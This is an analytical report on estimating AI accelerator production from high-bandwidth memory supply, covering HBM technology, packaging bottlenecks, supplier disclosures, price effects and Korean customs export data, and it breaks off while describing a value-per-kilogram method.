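# High-bandwidth memory shipments as a proxy for AI accelerator production

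## What high-bandwidth memory is and why its output tracks accelerator production

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of fast computer memory made by stacking memory dies vertically. The stack sits beside a processor in the same package, and a very wide connection links the two. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. Most HBM goes into AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct line.

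Outsiders do not know exactly how many accelerators these companies build. Nvidia and AMD report revenue for whole business segments, not chip by chip, and Google and Amazon install most of their chips in their own data centres. Analysts who want a number therefore look for a part that every accelerator needs and whose supply they can measure. HBM is a good candidate. Given how much HBM the memory makers shipped and how much an average accelerator carries, a division gives the count:

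*accelerators built ≈ HBM supplied ÷ average HBM per accelerator*

with both quantities in gigabytes (GB). How far to trust the answer depends on where the memory goes after it leaves the factory, and on how long it sits before someone uses it.

### Inside a stack

Ordinary computers keep their working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. A memory maker prints billions of storage cells on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. In a server, these dies usually sit on a plug-in module several centimetres from the processor. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the manufacturer stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies and connects them with through-silicon vias, vertical conductors that pass through the silicon. The DRAM dies sit on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory above it. The DRAM dies and base die together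 form one stack.

High-bandwidth memory gets its advantage from a wide connection to the processor. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, a study for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) compared a stack's 1,024-bit interface with the 64 bits of a standard DDR5 memory module, a sixteenfold difference. The wires are also millimetres long instead of centimetres, so moving each bit takes much less energy. AI work needs bandwidth more than most computing does, because a large model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run to terabytes, and a processor does nothing useful while it waits for them.

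AMD began developing HBM for gaming. It worked with SK Hynix, which produced the first version in 2013, and the memory appeared in AMD's graphics cards from 2015. Gamers saw little benefit for the extra cost, and AMD returned to GDDR, a cheaper graphics memory, after its 2017 cards. Meanwhile, Nvidia had put HBM in a data-centre GPU, the P100, in 2016. HBM lost its first consumer market early, which is partly why its output is now such a good indicator of AI hardware production.

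Successive generations have made the stacks faster and larger. SK Hynix started mass production of HBM2E in mid-2020 and of HBM3 in June 2022. An HBM3 stack held 16 GB with eight DRAM dies or 24 GB with twelve, and the twelve-die version moved 5.6 gigabits per second over each data pin, or about 0.7 terabytes per second for the stack. HBM3E, a faster revision, followed in 2024. HBM4, now entering volume use, doubles the interface width to 2,048 bits. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia wants about 11 gigabits per second per pin, which would give each stack roughly 2.8 terabytes per second. Memory makers find that speed hard to reach at acceptable yields, and Micron is having more difficulty than its two rivals.

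HBM's speed and stacking also require more silicon per bit. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of commodity DRAM, and that the ratio rises towards four with HBM4. A memory maker therefore cannot expand HBM output without giving up a lot of commodity DRAM output.

### From memory plant to finished accelerator

A memory stack has too many contacts, too close together, to connect directly to a circuit board or even to the substrate inside an ordinary chip package. It needs an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. The stacks sit on the interposer beside the logic die, the part that does the computing, and the step that joins them is called advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates the logic dies for most leading accelerators, calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

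Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia's H100 as having a GPU die of 814 square millimetres in the centre and six positions around it for memory. In the standard version, five positions hold 16 GB stacks, for 80 GB in all, and the sixth holds blank silicon that supports the package structurally. The H100 uses CoWoS-S, in which a single silicon interposer lies under all the components. This interposer is only about 100 microns thick and risks cracking at larger sizes, so for Blackwell, the next generation, Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a cheaper wiring layer.

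A memory stack reaches an accelerator in roughly these steps. SK Hynix fabricates the DRAM dies, stacks them, tests the stack and sells it to Nvidia, which may hold it in inventory as a raw material. Meanwhile, TSMC fabricates the logic die and spends one to four weeks testing and dicing the wafer. The stack and the logic die are then joined on the CoWoS line. The research group Epoch AI allows about eight weeks from that point for packaging, final assembly and testing, after which the accelerator is ready for sale. If the package fails, its memory is usually scrapped along with the logic die.

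Other designers work through partners. Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, uses Marvell and Alchip. TSMC does not do all of the packaging, either. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia used Amkor, a packaging contractor, for H200s bound for China, and that some TPUs and Trainium chips now use EMIB, Intel's rival packaging technology. An analyst who counts CoWoS wafers will miss accelerators that Intel or Amkor packaged, but counting HBM can still capture them because their memory comes from the same three suppliers.

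Nvidia is by far the largest buyer of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that it took 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, with Google at 8%, AMD at 7% and Amazon at 6%. The market-research firm TrendForce puts the same companies' shares at 68%, 9%, 10% and 8%. The two estimates agree closely on Nvidia but less well on the other three. Together, the four companies account for 90% in Epoch AI's estimate and 95% in TrendForce's, which leaves either 10% or 5% for all other buyers.

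### What has to be true for the count to work

The division gives a reliable count under three conditions. Accelerators must require HBM, because the method misses any that don't use it. Other products must use little HBM, or the count will include them. And HBM must be scarce enough that buyers use it soon after it ships, or the count will include memory still in storage.

Epoch AI's component estimates are the best public evidence on the link between HBM and accelerator production. Epoch AI starts with estimated chip sales by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, adds chips they had built but not sold, and calculates how much memory, packaging and logic those chips must have used. It then divides these amounts by its estimates of world supply. Because the calculation starts from chip numbers, it cannot confirm a chip count derived from HBM. It is more useful for showing what share of the memory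 supply went into these companies' chips.

| Share of supply | Four US designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | 10% | 5% | 7% |

A separate calculation by Epoch AI, which shifts the supply figures back to when the 2025 chips used each part, shows the same pattern, with over 90% for both HBM and packaging and about 12% for logic. Logic wafers would be a poor proxy because most go into phones, PCs and networking gear. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers together. Packaging would do nearly as well as memory on this measure, but TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so analysts have to rely on outside estimates, whereas the memory makers disclose at least some of what they sell.

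### Accelerators that do without HBM

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all advanced AI accelerators used HBM, and this is still nearly true of the chips that train the largest models. Most of the exceptions are chips for inference, which means running a trained model, and they fall into groups by the type of memory they use instead.

Some AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's L40S data-centre card, use GDDR, which sits on the circuit board around the processor and needs no interposer. Gaming cards with GDDR can also run AI models. Other accelerators, such as Qualcomm's AI200, use LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which offers a lot of capacity for the money but far less bandwidth. Groq and Cerebras built their processors around SRAM, which is memory on the logic silicon itself. SRAM is faster than HBM but takes up so much area that a single Groq chip holds only a few hundred megabytes,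 so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

There seems to be no good public estimate of how many accelerators without HBM ship. Epoch AI lists Groq among the designers it does not track, along with SambaNova, Tesla, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and Cambricon, though several of those do use HBM. Because an HBM count leaves out chips that don't use it, it underestimates total accelerator production. It may miss more of them in future, since every rise in the price of HBM makes designs without it more attractive. The omission is minor for estimates of large-scale training capacity but might matter for total inference capacity.

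### HBM that goes somewhere else

HBM is also used in some network switching chips, where it buffers traffic, in some FPGAs (chips that a customer can reconfigure after purchase), and in a few processors for scientific supercomputers. Separate volumes for these chips are as hard to find as those for accelerators without HBM, but Epoch AI's residual, the supply left after subtracting the four designers' use, gives an upper limit. In 2025 it was about 10% of a $35 billion market, or $3.5 billion. These chips can account for only part of that, because the residual also includes purchases by Chinese buyers, memory for Microsoft's and Meta's accelerators, stocks at intermediaries, and error in the model.

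The figures for 2024 look much worse, because the four designers took only about 66% of HBM by value, leaving some $6 billion unexplained. Chinese purchases probably account for most of that. Epoch AI puts the unexplained amount at $2.65 billion for the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of US export controls. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent them around 7 million stacks in December alone. The unexplained amount fell to about $940 million in the first quarter of 2025.

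Whether this weakens the proxy depends on which accelerators are being counted. Chinese companies bought HBM to put in accelerators too, so for a world total the condition held reasonably well even in 2024, apart from the question of when they used it. For American-designed accelerators it failed badly, because dividing all of that year's HBM by the memory in an Nvidia chip would have overestimated the number by about half. The controls then closed off much of the Chinese market, which made HBM a better proxy for production of American-designed accelerators.

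These are also shares of spending, while the proxy is based on gigabytes, and the price per gigabyte differs between generations of memory. If the HBM2E that China was buying cost less per gigabyte than the newer memory in Nvidia's chips, as one would expect, the US designers' share of capacity in 2024 was lower than 66%.

### The part that runs short

The condition about scarcity needs more care, because it can hold in one quarter and fail in the next. An accelerator needs memory, packaging and logic all at once, so whichever is shortest sets the number built:

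*N = min(M ÷ h, P, L)*

*M* is the HBM available, *h* the average amount per accelerator, *P* the number of packages the packaging lines can complete, and *L* the number of accelerators the available logic dies can supply. If memory limits production, the number of accelerators produced, *N*, equals *M ÷ h*, and the proxy gives an estimate. If packaging or logic dies limit production instead, *N* is less than *M ÷ h*, and the proxy gives only an upper bound.

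Suppose enough HBM arrives in one quarter for 1 million accelerators, but the packaging lines can finish only 800,000. Dividing HBM shipments by the amount used per accelerator gives an estimate of 1 million, which is 25% too high, and the memory for the other 200,000 goes into storage. In the next quarter, the same amount of HBM arrives, but packaging capacity has grown to 1.2 million, so the factories can build 1.2 million accelerators using the stored memory. The estimate is still 1 million, which is now too low, though the two-quarter total of 2 million is correct. The upper bound therefore applies to all the memory delivered up to a given date, including old stock, and an analyst who applies it to a single quarter can overestimate or underestimate production.

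The part in shortest supply has changed in recent years. In 2023, both packaging and HBM were scarce. TSMC's lines for the H100's logic ran below 70% of capacity, and Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia ordering wafers well ahead of need and storing them at TSMC until the packaging plants could catch up. Packaging then became the clear limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, so HBM counts for those quarters could give only an upper bound on accelerator production.

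TSMC expanded from about 39,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the four designers' share of packaging fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from between 64% and 68% throughout 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and between 92% and 97% in the second half. Chinese demand had collapsed, and newer chips such as Nvidia's B300 carried far more memory than the H100. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their production for the year. For the second half of 2025, dividing total HBM by HBM per chip should give something close to the real number of accelerators.

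Four American companies accounted for 66% of the world's HBM in 2024. Other customers bought the rest, and the memory makers may well have been selling everything they could produce. The 66% figure measures who got the memory and only indirectly how scarce it was.

The 97% figure for the last quarter of 2025 has a different weakness, because Epoch AI counts HBM as consumed when Nvidia buys it, even if it is still in Nvidia's raw materials inventory at the end of the year. Using the middle values of Epoch AI's assumptions, these unused stacks were worth about $1 billion in the quarter, or 9% of supply. They are evidence that Nvidia wanted every stack it could get, but they had not yet been built into accelerators. Epoch AI advises readers to rely on its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, and puts the chance that its estimate of the four designers' HBM use in 2025 exceeds total supply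 at around 5%.

The packaging average also combines two processes with different supply conditions. In mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S, the older process, were reportedly growing, while the supply of CoWoS-L stayed tight. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, so packaging may have continued to limit Nvidia's newest chips for some time after the average had dropped to the mid-80s.

### Which part is short in 2026

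Epoch AI's quarterly series ends with 2025, and the evidence since then points to several shortages at once, including a new one in logic chips. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and they expected TSMC to run those lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year. Rubin is also no longer a small part of the total. Shilov (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter of sales.

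TSMC's own behaviour supports this. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, reproduced in 张's *台积电法说会*, chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but was now doing so for 3 nm. It is converting 5 nm equipment and has decided to build another factory in Tainan. The earliest of the other new 3 nm plants should start volume production in the first half of 2027, but the Tainan factory will not start until the first half of 2028.

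Accounts of the packaging shortage differ less than they first appear to, because capacity can grow and still fall short of demand. Chiam and colleagues call CoWoS tight but easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a newsletter that draws on TrendForce's figures, has capacity growing to between 120,000 and 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with HBM allocation as the new limit. It has the shortfall narrowing from about 20% to 10%, which would still leave a shortage. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei called capacity "extremely tight" in July. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported the same month that Nvidia and others were still short of both advanced logic and packaging, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found little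 change in September.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the HBM shortage will last through 2027 and mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). This increase is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because ordinary DRAM has become so profitable that memory makers now want more money before they will give wafers to HBM. Some of the increase would have come even if accelerator makers had all the stacks they could use.

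A scenario from Chiam and colleagues suggests that the limits on logic and memory are close to each other. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers in 2026, TSMC could make logic for about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators. At 288 GB each, these would add a little under 5% to the year's total HBM demand. Even that small addition would be hard to supply, because all three HBM suppliers are sold out. An HBM count for 2026 is therefore best read as an upper bound on accelerator production, since limited logic or packaging may have kept some of the memory from being used in accelerators. The true figure is probably not far below that bound.

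## Estimating memory output from company accounts

The three memory makers publish revenue for broad product groups, growth rates for DRAM as a whole, and remarks about HBM that change from quarter to quarter, but none publishes how many gigabytes of HBM it ships. An analyst working from their accounts has to estimate one supplier's HBM revenue, scale it up to the world market, and divide by a price per gigabyte.

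### What the suppliers disclose

SK Hynix, the largest supplier, used to provide the most useful figures. Its management told investors that HBM made up about 30% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. In its third-quarter release that year, which TechPowerUp reproduced, the company also reported that HBM sales had grown more than 70% from the previous quarter and more than 330% from a year earlier. Its disclosure for 2025 was vaguer. BriefGlance's *SK Hynix Posts Record FY25 Results, Signals Continued HBM Dominance* reports only that HBM revenue more than doubled.

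SK Hynix's latest results, from 28 October 2026, cover July to September. In the earnings call, reproduced by 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said that bit shipments (the total memory capacity a supplier ships) grew about 10% for all DRAM, and that the average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s. His review of the quarter didn't include HBM revenue or HBM's share of DRAM revenue. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that SK Hynix expects HBM4 to pass HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter, so HBM4 had presumably not yet passed HBM3E on both measures in the third.

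SK Hynix's US share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), splits revenue into DRAM, NAND flash and other products. It also lists quarterly changes in DRAM bit shipments and prices back to 2023, in bands such as "Mid-20% Increase". These bands help an analyst reconstruct DRAM revenue but are nearly useless for estimating HBM volumes. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* calculates that HBM was only about 8% of SK Hynix's DRAM bits in 2025. Doubling HBM output would therefore have raised total DRAM bits by only about 8%, and changes in ordinary memory shipments can easily hide an increase of that size. Shipments of DDR5 for servers grew by more than 40% in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

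Samsung's management gives its HBM figures as ratios. 이데일리's *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026) quotes management as saying on the 29 October call that HBM4 revenue had more than tripled from the previous quarter and reached about 60% of HBM revenue. Samsung had also aimed to raise its share of the HBM market to match its share of the DRAM market in the second half of the year, and management believes it did so in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. The closest monetary figure is memory revenue of 140.7 trillion won, which includes NAND.

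Samsung's two HBM4 figures give only a rough idea of its total HBM growth because they don't show how revenue from older generations changed. If third-quarter HBM revenue is indexed to 100, HBM4 accounted for 60, up from less than 20 in the second quarter. If older generations brought in 40 in both quarters, total HBM revenue grew by at least two-thirds. If they fell from 60 to 40 as HBM4 replaced them, it grew by at least 25%.

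Micron once gave HBM revenue in dollars. It was over $1 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2025, grew by nearly 50% in the third, and came close to $2 billion in the fourth. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives that last figure, but its annual figure of $10 billion combines HBM with high-capacity memory modules and low-power server DRAM. Adding up the quarterly figures suggests that HBM was at least $4.5 billion of this. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron disclosed in June 2026 that twelve-die HBM4 was ramping about twice as fast as twelve-die HBM3E had, and that cumulative HBM4 revenue had passed $1 billion, though this total doesn't show how much came in any one quarter.

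Micron's most recent results, for June to August 2026, are even less useful. 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, lists revenue for four business units (core data centre, cloud memory, mobile and client, automotive and embedded), none of which is HBM. Management told investors that contracts covered most of its 2027 HBM supply, at much higher prices.

### From one supplier to the world market

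Epoch AI fills the gap with a simple calculation. It takes one supplier's HBM revenue and divides by that supplier's share of the world market:

*world HBM revenue = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of HBM revenue*

Epoch AI estimates SK Hynix's HBM revenue by multiplying the company's DRAM revenue by the percentage that management attributed to HBM. For Micron, it uses the dollar figures for HBM revenue. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm. For each quarter, Epoch AI uses the supplier with the more informative data, then checks the results against estimates of the annual market.

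The last quarter of 2024 shows how this works. SK Hynix's prospectus gives DRAM revenue of 14,037 billion won for the first quarter of 2025, or $9.67 billion at that quarter's average exchange rate of 1,452 won to the dollar. It also shows that DRAM bit shipments had fallen by a high single-digit percentage from the previous quarter while the average price in dollars stayed flat. Taking the fall as 8%, DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 was:

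*$9.67 billion ÷ 0.92 ≈ $10.5 billion*

HBM was 40% of this, or $4.2 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole market that quarter is $7.5 billion, which implies that SK Hynix had a share of about 56%:

*$4.2 billion ÷ 0.56 = $7.5 billion*

Small changes in either percentage noticeably affect the estimated world total. Management's 40% was a round number, and if the true figure was 38% or 42%, the total would be $7.1 billion or $7.9 billion. An error of five percentage points in the market share would put it anywhere from $6.9 billion to $8.2 billion.

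Counterpoint cannot observe SK Hynix's market share directly, so it must first estimate HBM revenue for all three suppliers. Dividing SK Hynix's revenue by that share therefore gives Counterpoint's own estimate of the world market, adjusted for any difference between its figure for SK Hynix's revenue and the one from the accounts. The accounts provide evidence only for SK Hynix's part of the total. Samsung's part still depends on Counterpoint's judgement, and outsiders know less about Samsung's HBM revenue than about the other suppliers'.

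Micron's accounts also pose a timing problem because its fiscal quarters end a month before calendar quarters. Its June-to-August revenue shares only two months with a July-to-September market share. If the market grows by 20% a quarter, as Epoch AI estimates it did in the third quarter of 2025, a world total calculated from the two will be about 6% too low.

### The quarterly series

Epoch AI's estimates of world HBM revenue, in billions of dollars, are:

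| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Second | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Third | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Sum of quarters | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Micron's estimate for the year | 18 | 35 |

The market grew about four and a half times in under two years, despite a drop in early 2025. That drop matches reports that HBM shipments contracted that quarter, after Chinese buyers had stocked up ahead of the export controls. Goldman Sachs estimated the 2025 market at $36 billion, close to Micron's figure, though both estimates probably draw on much of the same information.

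SK Hynix's disclosures only partly support Epoch AI's figures for individual quarters. Working back another quarter through the bands in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* gives DRAM revenue of about $9.1 billion for the third quarter of 2024. HBM was 30% of that, or $2.7 billion, which is again 56% of Epoch AI's world total. But SK Hynix also reported that its HBM sales grew by more than 70% that quarter, so they were at most $1.6 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates the world market at $3.5 billion for the second quarter, which would put SK Hynix's share at 46% or less.

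Either SK Hynix gained ten points of market share in three months, or the estimate of the world market for the second quarter is too high. If the company's share had stayed at 56%, the world market would have been about $2.9 billion that quarter. We can't tell which is right from the annual total, because the lower figure would bring 2024 to $17.8 billion, which is just as close to Micron's $18 billion as the original total. This supports Epoch AI's advice to trust its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, since an error of $600 million is 17% of that quarter but only 3% of the year.

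### Extending the estimate into 2026

Without a recent HBM percentage from SK Hynix, the calculation needs an outside estimate. In *SK Hynix postQ*, Ansari and Kyal (2026) cite an estimate from Visible Alpha, S&P Global's service for analysts' forecasts, that puts HBM revenue at 9.4 trillion won out of 58.3 trillion won of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. They do not explain how the two were separated. The exchange rate also matters, because SK Hynix sells mostly in dollars but reports in won, and the won moved a lot during 2026. At about 1,510 won to the dollar, the rate implied by market-research figures for SK Hynix's DRAM revenue that quarter, the HBM estimate converts to $6.2 billion.

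The next step is to establish market share, which is harder for 2026 than for 2024. Counterpoint puts SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the same figures without naming their source and compares them with the first quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's third-quarter shares for DRAM as a whole.

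| Supplier | HBM revenue, Q1 2026 | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | All DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

Dividing $6.2 billion by 50% gives a world market of about $12.4 billion. Reusing the first-quarter share of 58% would give $10.7 billion, about 14% less. The choice of research firm matters much less. IDC put SK Hynix's share at 56.4% in the first quarter, and using that figure instead of Counterpoint's changes that quarter's world total by about 3%. Rounding has an even smaller effect, though it explains why the second-quarter shares add up to 101%.

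Samsung's HBM share probably rose again in the third quarter. If it matched the company's DRAM share, as Samsung's management says, it was around 38%, which leaves about 62% for SK Hynix and Micron together. Management has an interest in making this claim, but the growth of HBM4 makes it plausible.

### Why shares of revenue and shares of bits differ

These are shares of revenue, and a supplier with 38% of revenue may not ship 38% of the gigabytes. The two shares match only if all suppliers get the same average price per gigabyte, which would require them to sell the same mix of generations on similar terms. Their mixes differed in the third quarter of 2026, when HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue but probably less than half of SK Hynix's. SK Hynix's management told investors that HBM4 sells for more than the previous generation.

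If HBM4 cost 50% more per gigabyte than HBM3E, and made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue and 45% of everyone else's, Samsung's 38% share of revenue would correspond to just under 37% of the gigabytes. The generation mix alone makes little difference here, even with a large price premium. Contract terms could make a bigger difference, since a supplier trying to win back a customer may accept a lower price, but outsiders can't see the terms.

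In late 2024, Samsung's share of gigabytes was probably higher than its share of revenue because of its HBM2E sales to China. Epoch AI's calculation starts with revenue, so it needs the revenue share. An analyst who started with one supplier's output in gigabytes would need that supplier's share of gigabytes instead. Using the wrong share would carry the difference between the two directly into the estimated world total.

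### From dollars to gigabytes

Generations of HBM have different prices, so the conversion should treat each one separately:

*gigabytes shipped = (HBM4 revenue ÷ HBM4 price per GB) + (HBM3E revenue ÷ HBM3E price per GB) + …*

Hardly anyone outside the industry has good data on HBM prices, because suppliers negotiate them privately with a few large customers. Analysts piece them together from press reports and forecasts. Epoch AI gives a range of $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2E at the end of 2024. In its cost model, the components of an Nvidia H200 cost $3,480 in total. The chip carries 141 GB of HBM3E, so the model's figure for that memory must be less than $25 per gigabyte. It must in fact be well below that, since the total also covers the logic die, the packaging and other parts.

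TrendForce's average price for 2026 is $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.36 per gigabyte. Surprisingly, this falls within Epoch AI's range for HBM2E, a much older product. Chinese buyers may have paid extra in 2024 to get memory before the export controls took effect, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

Dividing the $12.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026 by $13.36 per GB gives about 930 million GB. If the true price was 10% lower, the same revenue represents 1.03 billion GB, and if it was 10% higher, 840 million. Using a price that is 10% too low makes both the gigabyte estimate and the accelerator count 11% too high. The annual average price may also be a little too high for the second quarter, because HBM4 made up more of the mix later in the year.

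Stack height affects the price too. Some customers want to move from twelve-die to eight-die stacks to spread limited memory over more accelerators. On the call that 董 reproduces, SK Hynix's management explained that supplying the same capacity in shorter stacks takes more base dies and assembly work. A gigabyte may therefore cost more in an eight-die stack than in a twelve-die stack of the same generation.

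Epoch AI avoids this conversion by keeping the world market in dollars and pricing the memory in each company's chips. A pricing error then distorts the companies' shares but not the world total.

### When prices move faster than output

Revenue tracks growth in output reasonably well when prices are stable, but in 2026 they were not. SK Hynix's first-quarter DRAM revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier. Multiplying together the ranges in its prospectus shows that its average price rose by a factor of about 2.2, while bit shipments grew by only 30% to 40%.

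Samsung's figures are more extreme. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, reports that Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times the 2025 average. Memory revenue was 336 trillion won in that period, against 104 trillion in all of 2025, so average monthly revenue was 4.3 times as high. Dividing 4.3 by 3.7 gives volume growth of roughly a sixth. This estimate is only approximate because it covers NAND as well as DRAM and the average price depends on the product mix.

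Most of that price rise was in ordinary memory, so applying SK Hynix's old HBM percentages now overstates its HBM revenue. HBM was about 40% of its DRAM revenue in 2025, by Culpium's calculation, but only 16% in the second quarter of 2026, on Ansari and Kyal's figures. Applying 40% to the new DRAM revenue would give HBM revenue of 23 trillion won, two and a half times their estimate. HBM's share of revenue could have fallen this far even if SK Hynix made no less HBM. With HBM at 8% of bits and 40% of revenue, a bit of HBM cost 7.7 times as much as a bit of other DRAM. (Culpium's figure of five times seems to compare HBM with an average that includes HBM.) If HBM had stayed at 8% of bits, a drop in that ratio to 2.2 would be enough to explain the lower share of revenue.

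Revenue alone also doesn't show changes in HBM's own price. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's HBM revenue was close to what analysts had expected, but shipments were 7.4% below the consensus forecast and prices were 6.1% above it. An analyst who divided the revenue by the expected price would have overestimated the gigabytes shipped by 6%.

The gap between revenue and output will probably widen. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and by 15% to 20% for all DRAM including HBM. HBM must be raising the average, through higher prices, a larger share of sales, or both. At TrendForce's forecast price for 2027, which works out at $29.60 per gigabyte, HBM revenue could double that year even if memory makers shipped about 10% fewer gigabytes than in 2026.

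## Estimating memory output from Korean export records

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, and their main customers have it packaged abroad. Most of it therefore passes through Korean customs, and analysts can use the export records to estimate HBM revenue without relying on what the two companies choose to disclose. The records also come out sooner than company accounts.

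### What Korean customs publishes

The Korea Customs Service publishes provisional export totals for the first ten and first twenty days of each month. On 11 September 2026, for example, it put exports for 1 to 10 September at $34.97 billion, with semiconductor exports up more than 270% on a year earlier, according to *9월 초 수출도 고공행진…반도체 1년 새 270% 급증* (안, 2026). The trade ministry publishes full-month totals on the first day of the following month. *반도체 603억달러 '질주'…韓 수출 1조달러 시대 가시권* (박, 2026) reports that chip exports reached $60.3 billion in September, half of all Korean exports.

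These headline figures combine all semiconductors, so an analyst looking for HBM needs the records by product code. Bizhankook explains that the first six digits of a customs code are international and that Korea extends the code to as many as ten. Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)?* lists code 8542.32.3000 under memories, measured in units and kilograms. The description doesn't mention HBM, but people who use the data call the category MCP, for multi-chip package. KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) explains that MCP usually means HBM together with mobile memory.

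Product figures are available within the month too. 이 (2026), in *6월 메모리 반도체 수출 '사상 최대' 경신 임박*, uses customs data for 1 to 20 June 2026 and labels the category "MCP (HBM)". Exports in that category rose 51% month on month. Scaling up a twenty-day figure can underestimate the monthly total, because exporters often ship more in the last ten days, before shipping deadlines and the close of their accounts. At a constant daily rate, memory exports of $23 billion in twenty days would give $34.5 billion for the month, but 이 expected between $38 billion and $42 billion.

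### Separating HBM from mobile memory

Analysts use three clues to identify HBM in the export records, starting with where the goods were made. KED Aicel, a Korean data service, assigns MCP exports from Icheon and Cheongju to SK Hynix, and those from Pyeongtaek, Yongin, Suwon, Cheonan and Asan to Samsung. This separates the two companies' exports, but it distinguishes HBM from mobile memory only if a company packages them in different places.

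Provincial figures are cruder. Samsung packages HBM in South Chungcheong, which contains Cheonan and Asan. SK Hynix has sites in Cheongju, in North Chungcheong, and Icheon, in Gyeonggi. It was installing more HBM4 packaging equipment at Cheongju in June, according to *SK Hynix readies HBM4 packaging push as Nvidia demand grows* (Wang, 2026). Gyeonggi also contains Pyeongtaek, Yongin and Suwon, so its exports can include both companies' products.

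The destination of exports also helps distinguish HBM from mobile memory. HBM goes to the places that package accelerators, above all TSMC's plants in Taiwan, while most mobile memory goes to countries that assemble phones. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook Sample* (2025) treats Taiwan's memory imports from Korea as an indicator of HBM use at TSMC, and reports that they rose 92% from a year earlier and 13% from the previous month. But Taiwan also imports ordinary Korean DRAM for the servers it builds, so total memory imports track HBM less closely than MCP imports do.

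Value per kilogram is the third clue. HBM is worth much more by weight than mobile memory, so the average for a province depends on how much of each it exports:

*average value per kg = x × (HBM value per kg) + (1 − x) × (mobile memory value per kg)*

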